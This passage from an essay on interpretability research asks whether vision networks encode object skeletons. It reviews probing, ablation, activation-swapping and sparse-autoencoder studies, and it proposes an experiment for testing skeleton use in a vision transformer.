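For each network, the researchers trained classifiers on its activations for photographs of two objects, then tested them on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier with 5 to 300 photographs and kept the best result. The networks mostly matched only the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or with incomplete outlines. The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), reports that the only networks to equal children had received more examples of objects than a child could possibly see.

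This finding is about how much experience recognition takes, so it doesn't rule out skeletons in networks trained on huge collections. The comparison is uneven because the classifiers learned only from photographs, while preschoolers have probably seen many drawings in picture books.

The better networks' results don't point to a skeleton either. Recurrent networks, which process an image repeatedly, generally did better than feed-forward versions of the same design. They could be using the extra cycles to fill gaps in a contour from the pieces on either side. Training on altered textures also helped, perhaps by making the networks rely less on surface texture, which the outlines lack.

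### Scrambled solids

In *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models*, Fu, Kellman and Lu (2026) applied the scrambling test to three-dimensional objects. They used point clouds, which represent an object as up to 1,024 dots on its surface, with no texture or continuous outline. They compared people with two networks, DGCNN and Point Transformer, trained to name objects from point clouds. DGCNN combines information from points with similar features. Point Transformer applies attention to each point's 16 nearest neighbours and repeatedly keeps only a quarter of the points, so that each remaining point summarises a larger region.

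With only 20 percent of the dots, people named 86.4 percent of upright objects correctly, compared with 87.1 percent for Point Transformer and 48.6 percent for DGCNN. When the researchers rebuilt the objects from increasingly large blocks, people and Point Transformer declined gradually, while DGCNN held steady and then dropped sharply. Fu and colleagues call DGCNN brittle for this reason, but with the largest blocks it still scored 74.3 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for people.

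Neither of these tests changes the arrangement of the parts. In a third experiment, researchers moved parts such as an airplane's wings and tail to random positions. People's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to between 70 and 75. We can't tell how much scrambling harmed the networks overall, because for each network the researchers kept only the scrambled objects that it still labelled as before. They therefore tested each network on the objects selected for the other one. DGCNN scored 74 percent and Point Transformer 64, which they take as evidence that Point Transformer depends more on overall shape. The gap is five objects out of 50, and the two sets contained different objects, so it could easily be chance.

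The evidence about mechanism is stronger, though it comes mostly from the test with fewer dots. Removing attention from Point Transformer lowered its accuracy slightly, while removing the step that reduces the number of points made it much worse on sparse objects. When objects kept only 20 percent of their dots, adding that step to DGCNN raised its accuracy from 48.6 to 82.9 percent. The added step also brought DGCNN's pattern of accuracy across all three experiments closer to people's.

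This need not conflict with the anagram study, where attention was crucial, because attention has a different reach in the two networks. In Point Transformer, it reaches only a point's nearest neighbours, so it can't connect distant parts until the network has thinned out the points between them. In DINOv2, attention can connect any two patches in a single layer. Both results suggest that a network needs some way to combine information from distant parts of an object, and that more than one design can provide it.

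A network can merge dots into coarser summaries without computing a medial axis. Point Transformer keeps a subset of the original dots at each stage, and those dots lie on the object's surface, whereas the medial axis lies inside it. The features attached to a dot could in principle record its distance from the axis, but a summary of nearby surfaces would also help the network cope with missing dots.

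## How can one test whether a network uses a skeleton?

To test whether a network uses a skeleton, a researcher has to change the skeleton information inside it and see whether its answer changes. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the network's activations, and later layers may ignore it. Unused information is probably common, because training doesn't force a network to discard it.

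The two main ways to change the skeleton information are ablation, which removes it, and swapping, which replaces it with the corresponding information from another image. The conclusions a researcher can draw from either method depend on what they measure afterwards.

### Removing the direction that a probe reads

A linear probe with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ turns a patch's activations $h$ into the reading $h \cdot w + b$. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and this formula removes it:

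$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

Suppose a patch has only two activations, (6, 0), and the probe adds them, so $w$ = (1, 1) and $b$ = 0. The reading is 6. The formula subtracts 3 from each activation, which gives (3, −3) and a reading of 0. The difference between the two activations is still 6, because the formula changes the activations only along $w$.

Sanghavi used this formula in the depth study described earlier. The table gives results for five of the 13 places he probed. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer, and depth errors are in metres.

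| Layer | Boundaries: average precision | Depth error | Depth error without the probe's direction | Depth error without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.127 | 2.850 | 1.228 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 2.291 | 0.874 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 1.305 | 0.892 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 | 1.601 | 0.874 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 | 2.331 | 0.992 |

Boundaries were easiest to decode at layer 5. Sanghavi reports that depth was easiest to decode at layer 8 and concludes that the network computes local structure before spatial layout. The evidence for this order is weak, since the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8 to the nearest millimetre. His more flexible probes also decoded depth best at layer 6 and boundaries best at layers 6 and 7.

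Removing the depth probe's direction caused the 49 to 165 percent rise mentioned earlier. The paper reports that removing random directions had an effect of under 1 percent, but its own figures show a rise of about 9 percent at layer 0 and 1.6 percent at layer 6.

Most of this contrast follows from arithmetic. Once the direction is removed, $h' \cdot w$ is zero for every patch, so the probe predicts the same depth, $b$, everywhere, and its error depends only on how far $b$ is from the true depths. A random direction in 768 dimensions is usually almost at right angles to $w$, so removing it barely changes the prediction.

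The result at layer 0 confirms that one can learn little about the network from the rise in error. At that layer, no patch has received information from any other, and the probe's error is only slightly lower than on an untrained network (1.127 metres compared with 1.195). Yet removing the probe's direction raises the error by 153 percent, nearly as much as at any other layer. The rise is small at layer 6 only because the probe's constant happened to be closer to the true depths, whereas Sanghavi suggests that depth is spread over several directions there.

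So the experiment shows that the depth information this probe used lay along the probe's direction. The other 767 dimensions may still contain depth information, and testing that would require training a new probe on them. Sanghavi acknowledges that a fully causal claim that the network's labels depend on depth would require intervening on its classification scores.

### Measuring the network's own answers

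Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this stronger kind of test on BERT, a language network that predicts words. To remove a grammatical property, they trained a probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe used from BERT's activations, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

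| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The probe identified the ends of phrases far more often than guessing, which would be right 58.5 percent of the time, but removing this information from BERT did no harm. Information about parts of speech did matter, since removing it hurt BERT much more than removing 264 random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing almost any 738 would ruin the model.

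Removing a property can also remove information that is merely correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This restored performance for parts of speech (97.3 percent) but not fully for grammatical relations (73.8 percent). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) makes this check one of four requirements. The others are that a probe can detect the property, that removing it hurts performance, and that random removal hurts performance less. The paper also proposes two removal methods that should be more precise.

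Whether a network uses a property can depend on the task. In the first experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3 percent. Similarly, a skeleton could help a network recognize silhouettes even if it is irrelevant for clear photographs.

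### Swapping activations between images

Removing information from a network can show that the network needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that swapping activations comes closer to testing whether the information is enough to produce a particular answer. The researcher runs the network on image A and stores some of its activations, then runs it on image B with those activations in place of B's own. If the answer for B moves towards the answer for A, the swapped activations affect the answer.

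The swap can cover a whole layer, a few patches or a single direction. To swap only the direction $w$, the researcher computes

$$h_B' = h_B + \frac{(h_A - h_B) \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

If $h_B$ is (6, 0), $h_A$ is (2, 0) and $w$ is again (1, 1), the result is (4, −2). The probe's output is now 2, the same as for image A.

The swap in this example can also give a misleading result. The second activation is 0 in both images but −2 after the swap. If the later layers ignore the first activation and respond to the second, the swap changes the network's answer, although the two images differ only in an activation that the network ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this as activating a dormant pathway, and they found cases of it in language models.

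Swapping the whole activation exposes the problem, because it gives (2, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), in one case Makelov and colleagues studied, swapping a single direction reduced the network's preference for one name over another by 46.7 percent, while swapping the whole activation changed it by only 8 percent. A single-direction swap is therefore more convincing if swapping the whole activation has a similar or larger effect. Other researchers have replied, however, that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

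The result of a swap also depends on the layer where it is made. In the counting network that Huang and Chang studied, probes could read the count from the CLS token with about 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the network's answer only when the swap was made in the final layers. Someone who tried only a middle layer would have concluded that the network didn't use the token.

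Sanghavi also tried single-direction swaps on 20 pairs of images with very different depths. After a swap at layer 8, the depth reading at layer 9 moved 76 percent of the way to the other image's reading, but the reading at layer 12 moved only 18 percent. He takes this as evidence that the network recalculates depth at each layer. The swapped signal may instead persist, while the later probes, which have their own weights, read different directions. He again measured the effect only with probes.

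### Changing a picture by editing depth

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) measured the output of the first version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text descriptions. Its training included no depth labels.

They trained linear probes to predict how far each point in the finished picture was from the viewer and which pixels belonged to the main object. Other networks supplied the correct answers. The object probe's Dice score, a measure of overlap with a maximum of 1, was 0.85 by the last of 15 noise-removal steps, compared with at most 0.30 for an untrained control. The probe could outline the object as early as the second step, when the picture still looked like noise.

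To test whether the network used the information the probe detected, the researchers shifted the object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and adjusted the activations in the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. They kept the text and starting noise the same. The median overlap between the object and the shifted mask was 0.69 in the finished pictures, compared with 0.46 in the unedited ones. Shifting the depth map in the same way reduced the median depth error relative to the shifted map from 1.02 to 0.63.

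The study compared its edits only with no edit at all, so it lacks a control for random edits of the same size. I don't think this matters much for the main conclusion, because a random edit could spoil a picture but would rarely move the object to a chosen place. It is less certain what the edited activations represent. Shifting a depth map also shifts the outlines in it, so a general signal for "object here" could explain both results. This is the most important confusion to avoid when testing for skeletons, because moving an object's mask also moves its skeleton.

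Later work has mostly extended the probing. *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) describes linear probes for surface direction and material as well as depth, at different layers and steps of a newer generator. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports corrupting each block of several video generators in turn, but the experiment used probes on the generators' own activations to score how physically plausible the resulting videos were.

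Ding (2026) found in *Beyond the Training Cameras* that an edit can fail even when later layers depend on the information. Using pictures of two objects seen from different directions, Ding found two dimensions in PixArt-α, another image generator, that encoded the viewing direction. Setting both dimensions to their averages raised the error of a probe on the next block from 7 to 37 degrees. A control that removed at least as much variation raised it only to 9 degrees, so the later blocks got much of their information about direction from those two dimensions.

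But when Ding set these dimensions to a new direction during generation, requesting rotations of 90 and 180 degrees, the view turned by at most 7 degrees. The objects' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground did change. He attributes the small rotation to editing only the patches on the two objects, since the viewpoint also depends on the floor and background. The test covered only eight pictures.

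Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can contain correct depth information that has too little influence on their answers. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked the model Qwen3-VL-8B which of two objects was closer. In scenes where the closer object was higher in the picture, which is usually a sign of distance, a linear readout from the model was right 99.0 percent of the time, but the model's answer was right only 42.8 percent of the time.

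Strengthening the depth signal at the two objects raised this to 71.4 percent. Pushing the activations in random directions left it at 41.5 percent, and reversing the depth edit shifted answers the other way. The same method had a much smaller effect on some models, such as Gemma-4-12B, which went from 34.0 to 37.6 percent. The push was also very large, equal in length to the layer's average activation vector. The experiment therefore shows that depth information can change Qwen's answers, but gives weaker evidence of how much it normally affects them.

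### A proposed experiment for skeletons

Nobody seems to have run a test like this on skeletons, so the following design is a proposal. It uses four shapes and a vision transformer trained to name objects. The shapes are a T and a straight bar, each in a thin and a thick version, so that skeleton and surface form vary separately, as in the earlier similarity tests.

The thin shapes could be 48 pixels (three patches) wide and the thick ones 80 pixels (five patches). Their centre lines should run down the middle of a patch and have the same length in both versions. The skeletons won't match perfectly, because the axis of a T's crossbar dips towards the stem where they meet, by 6 pixels in the thin T and 10 in the thick one. The experimenter should leave the patches around that joint unedited.

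The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the pruned skeleton on other shapes, and continue only if it passes the controls for blur, distance and segmentation masks.
2. Run the network on a thin T and on a second shape, the donor, in the same position.
3. In one layer, swap the probe's direction $w$ at every patch, on and off the axis, so that the T's activations carry the donor's skeleton reading.
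4. Let the later layers run normally and record the network's 1,000 label scores.

After step 3, the probe is certain to read the donor's skeleton, so the result to measure is the change in the label scores. None of the network's labels is correct for a plain T, but the scores still differ between shapes. Unedited images show how the scores change on average from T to bar and from thin to thick. A regression then measures how much of each change the edit produces, where 0 means none and 1 means the full difference.

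The table shows what to expect when the edited image is a thin T.

| Donor | Skeleton code that the network uses | Skeleton code that is idle | Segmentation mask that the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick T | No change | No change | Scores move towards thick |
| Thin bar | Scores move towards bar | No change | Scores move towards bar |
| Thick bar | Scores move towards bar only | No change | Scores move towards bar and thick |

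The thick donors can distinguish a skeleton from a mask, which the thin bar can't do because changing a T's skeleton into a bar's also changes which patches the object covers. A distance map would give roughly the same pattern of results as a mask. If the network encodes a mask or a skeleton but doesn't use it, the results would look the same for both, so only the probe's controls can distinguish them.

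Even if the network uses the skeleton, the edit probably won't move the scores all the way, because the edited activations would still contain the T's edges and the network could get the shape from them. But the edit should move the scores the right way, and clearly further than edits along random directions do. The random edits should change the activations by the same amount as the skeleton edit, and some should use directions in which the activations normally vary a lot.

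The experimenter also needs to swap the complete activations of the same patches. If this doesn't move the scores towards the donor's, the layer is unsuitable for the test, and a failed skeleton swap there is uninformative. If the complete swap has much less effect than the skeleton swap, the skeleton swap has probably activated a dormant pathway. Concluding that the network doesn't use the skeleton code would require evidence from several layers, edited separately and together, because later layers might rebuild the skeleton from the outline.

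Plain shapes can't show whether skeletons help the network name things, so the experimenter could repeat the swaps with silhouettes that it names correctly, such as a hammer and a camel. If skeletons help, the swap should raise the score for the donor's name. The experimenter could also remove every direction that predicts the skeleton, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammar, and compare the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. If the swaps work but removing the skeleton directions lowers accuracy no more than removing random ones, the network can use a skeleton but doesn't need one to name objects in ordinary photographs.

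## What would finding a skeleton say about a network's features?

Researchers give a network's features names, such as "curve" or "dog head", and use them to predict what the network will do with new images. "Skeleton" would be an unusually informative name because it describes how an object's parts join, but it would also be easy to misapply because simpler names often fit the same recorded activity.

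### Four names for one unit

Suppose a researcher shows a network filled discs 20 pixels across, and one unit's activation peaks at the centre of each. A disc's centre is its entire medial axis, or skeleton. It is also the point furthest from the edge, the object's centre of mass, and the point midway between two edges 20 pixels apart. The unit could therefore be responding to the skeleton, distance to the edge, the object's centre, or a thickness of 20 pixels, and all four would fit the recordings perfectly.

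Testing the unit on a lopsided ring would distinguish between the four names. The ring is a disc 120 pixels across with a round hole 60 pixels across, centred 10 pixels to the right of the disc's centre. The band around the hole is 20 pixels wide at the far right and 40 at the far left. Its medial axis is an ellipse that runs along the middle of the band, and its centre of mass lies in the hole. The table gives the activation expected under each name, on a scale where the unit's peak on the original discs is 1.

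| Place in the ring | Skeleton | Distance to edge | Object centre | Thickness of 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the narrow side | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle of the wide side | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide side, 10 pixels from the outer edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre of mass, in the hole | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No two columns match, so this one image rules out at least three of the names, whereas an ordinary photograph might rule out none. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people studied the images that most activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it responded, and then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. This is a good test of whether people can predict a feature, but if the new image showed a ball, they would click on the same spot whichever of the four names they believed.

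In *Zoom In*, an essay that proposes studying networks unit by unit, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) similarly warn that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features.

Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence for units they call curve detectors in the convolutional network InceptionV1. Two are photographs that strongly activate a unit and images optimised to activate it. For the disc unit, both might show round blobs, which fit all four names. Synthetic shapes such as the ring would help more. Tracing the weights would too, because a skeleton unit needs input that compares opposite edges. Olah and colleagues also checked which later features take input from the curve detectors, and they set weights by hand to reproduce the detectors' behaviour. For skeletons, the erosion network described earlier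 could serve as the hand-built version.

### Why a skeleton doesn't fit in one direction

The first claim in *Zoom In* is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, like those that linear probes detect. A feature's strength at each location is therefore a single number. That suits a property such as "there is fur here" and could suit "the medial axis passes through this patch", but a skeleton includes much more information than that.

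One difficulty is that a branch has an angle, and angles wrap around. Branches at 1° and 179° are almost parallel, yet they would be at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 180. A network could avoid this by storing the angle θ as a point on a circle,

$$(\cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta),$$

where 1° and 179° are close together. This takes two dimensions, and no single direction can replace them.

The number of branches also varies between shapes. After pruning, a letter I has one branch, a Y has three and an H has five, joined at two places. Each branch has its own position, length and angle, and a radius that changes along it. In a fixed list of features, each with one number, it isn't obvious which features would describe the fifth branch of an H and go unused for a Y.

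Researchers now often look for directions with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each set of activations $x$ as a sum of a few features. It learns a large collection of directions $d_i$ and an encoder that chooses their strengths $z_i$, most of them zero, to make

$$\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2$$

small. Because it can use only a few features at a time, it may find it cheaper to cut a circle into slices than to represent it with two axes. If only one feature can be active for the angle, 12 evenly spaced directions leave at most 6.7 percent of the squared length unexplained. Each then covers 15° of branch angle.

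If the autoencoder also divided branches into four widths and three positions within a patch, it would need 12 × 4 × 3, or 144, features for straight branches alone, and more for ends and junctions. A researcher might accurately name one of them "thin, steep bar near the left of the patch", but someone reading the 144 names separately would be unlikely to conclude that the network computes skeletons.

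The training method can also discard the spatial layout. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on activations from 10 positions in each training image, in shuffled order. An autoencoder trained this way can find the arrangement of an object's branches only if the network has already encoded that arrangement in the activations at a single position.

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove a general version of this point. Scrambling an image's patches, and moving each patch's activations and features with it, does not change the score on the standard training objective. The objective therefore can't favour features that form a connected line over features scattered across the image.

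### What autoencoders do with curved features

Several 2026 studies test how autoencoders handle features that lie on a curve or surface in activation space. None of them tests skeletons, but an angle stored on a circle is one such feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small, fixed group of features represents the whole curve. In shattering, different features cover different stretches of it. In dilution, many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group is enough. The researchers first mixed known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a synthetic 128-dimensional space. Autoencoders came closest to capture when they could use about four features at a time.

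They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and found dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of the researchers work, gives temperature as an example. One feature at the cold end of the curve is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and another at the hot end has a label about extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its part of the curve, but neither shows that the model has a single scale for temperature. A scale for branch width could similarly look like separate features for thin legs and thick trunks.

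*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from vision. It develops block-sparse featurizers, which group directions into blocks and switch whole blocks on or off. The size of a block's activity indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of the feature it is.

In InceptionV1, the original curve detectors and Gorton's autoencoder features each respond to a narrow range of orientations. A single block of 16 directions responded to every orientation. Its activity combined several repeating patterns, and the first three accounted for 89 percent of its variance. The second repeats every 180°, and a code for the angle of a skeleton branch would have to do the same. But the block represents curved lines and boundaries, and is not evidence that the network finds the points midway between them.

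The same study offers a better template for a skeleton test. Fel and colleagues rendered 12 3D models under a moving simulated sun, then searched the vision transformer DINOv3 for blocks that changed with the light. One block followed the brightness of the scene across different objects and sun positions. An experimenter could instead move a limb along a body, or bend it, and search for blocks that follow the change across several surface forms. The search would cover thousands of blocks, so the experimenter would need to confirm any match on new objects.

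Blocks don't fully prevent features from splitting. In an outside check, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used a synthetic dataset of 128 features, half straight lines and half curved. The best-matching block explained 77 percent of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36 percent for single autoencoder features. But some curved features still split between two blocks, even with exactly as many blocks as features. A new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 percent.

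They also trained block-sparse featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP. Most features in these networks were split among several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks together to see an effect. So if removing one feature changed nothing, that would be weak evidence that the network doesn't use skeletons.

The varying number of branches is harder still to represent, because each block has a fixed number of dimensions. When Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, none of the four selection rules they tried got training to match simple features to small blocks and complex ones to large blocks. Representing a skeleton would need something more flexible, such as a set of blocks at different patches and information about which ones connect.

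Mencattini and colleagues address the layout more directly. Their autoencoder splits the features at each patch into a smooth part, which should be similar across neighbouring patches, and a local part for details such as boundaries. On DINOv2, this split improved the match between each labelled kind of object or region and its best feature. With one type of autoencoder, the score rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent of what a linear probe achieved.

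However, this could make a skeleton harder to find, because the method penalises differences between neighbouring patches in the smooth part, and a thin line has many of them. A 3-by-3 block of active patches shares 12 sides with inactive ones, while a row of nine shares 20. The method also rebuilt activations less accurately than a standard autoencoder, and the gap was largest for patterns that change sharply from patch to patch. The local part might preserve a skeleton, but someone would have to test this with thin shapes.

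### Do networks share our concepts, or do we read them in?

*Zoom In* also claims that features connect into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If the latter is true, finding a skeleton in one network would be a reason to expect it in others. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence for the general claim "anecdotal".

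A much larger test supports part of it. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 162 networks to 22,248 pictures of objects. For each network, they used 50 dimensions to summarise the similarities between pictures, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. People judged whether the 64 pictures that scored highest on a dimension shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither.

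People found no clear meaning in 78 percent of the dimensions that reappeared least, but in only 4 percent of those that reappeared most. In that second group, 80 percent involved a shared concept such as animals or food. Untrained networks scored near the minimum for shared dimensions, so training produces the agreement. The pattern also held at three earlier depths in the networks.

This makes it hard to argue that researchers are only reading human-recognisable features into the network. But dimensions specific to one network contributed as much as shared dimensions to how similarly it represented different pictures. A list of the features that people recognise would therefore omit much of what a network represents.

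The opposing view is that researchers find human concepts because they look for them. *Zoom In* itself describes sceptics who think that networks rely mainly on texture or imperceptible patterns, and that people have misunderstood the units that seem meaningful. It also reports a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who saw only its responses to cats would reasonably but wrongly call it a cat detector.

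Better tools don't remove this risk. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting directions one at a time can suggest a meaning that isn't there. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "door". Automatic labels for the autoencoder features on this curve include words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history and descriptions of triangles. The rhyming explanation is clearly better, but a person also chose it after looking at examples, so it needs testing on new words too.

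Skeletons are especially open to this objection because the concept comes from geometry and human vision, and experimenters often build their test objects from medial-axis pieces, as Srinath and colleagues did. The evidence for shared features doesn't help much. Curve detectors respond to pieces of outline, and the shared dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found mostly describe kinds of object. A skeleton lies between these levels, and networks could share features for both curves and animals but get from one to the other in different ways. Calling a feature a skeleton is therefore justified only if that description predicts the feature's activations on shapes that weren't used to choose the description.

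### What each result would allow us to predict

If interventions showed that a network uses a skeleton to name objects, researchers could predict its answers to some new images. Bending a horse's leg should change the score for "horse" less than moving the leg to the horse's neck, because only the second change alters how the branches join. Thickening a silhouette's limbs should also have little effect, provided the network uses the skeleton without the radii. The network's mistakes should follow the same pattern, so it might confuse a pencil with a baseball bat. These predictions would hold only for the kinds of image, such as silhouettes, on which researchers had shown that the network uses the skeleton.

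Finding that a network uses a skeleton wouldn't be enough to predict how well it handles partly hidden objects, because the skeleton could be computed from either the visible parts or the inferred whole. If a strip in the background colour covers the middle of a bar, the visible shape is two short bars with two separate skeletons. A network that computes the skeleton of what is visible should then do badly, while one that first infers the complete object, as people seemed to do with Firestone and Scholl's partly hidden triangle, should do better.

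A skeleton that the network contains but doesn't use would support none of these predictions. VGG-19 still labeled a camel as a camel after the camel's parts had been rearranged, and a network could do the same while containing an accurate skeleton. The finding would still be interesting, because it would show that training on labels can produce a skeleton as a by-product. It could also be useful, since engineers could read skeletons from the network without retraining it. But finding a skeleton with a probe would not be a good reason to trust the network with unusual drawings.

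Failing to find a skeleton would be evidence only against the kinds of skeleton that researchers could have detected. To test what they can detect, they can add an artificial skeleton signal to the activations and weaken it until the probe no longer detects it. If a linear probe reliably detects this signal at a tenth of the strength of the network's edge signals, but finds nothing in the original activations, that would be good evidence against a skeleton signal of that form and strength. The evidence would apply only to the layers and images tested, under the chosen pruning rule.

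It would be little evidence for or against a skeleton based on the solid object instead of its silhouette, or one stored as fragments like those in monkey neurons. A failed edit would also be limited evidence. Goodfire describes a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley and stores the car's position along a curve. Moving the activations along the curve slid the car smoothly up and down the hill, but moving them in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images or made the car jump. If a network stores a limb's angle along a curve, a straight-line edit could fail even though the network uses that angle.
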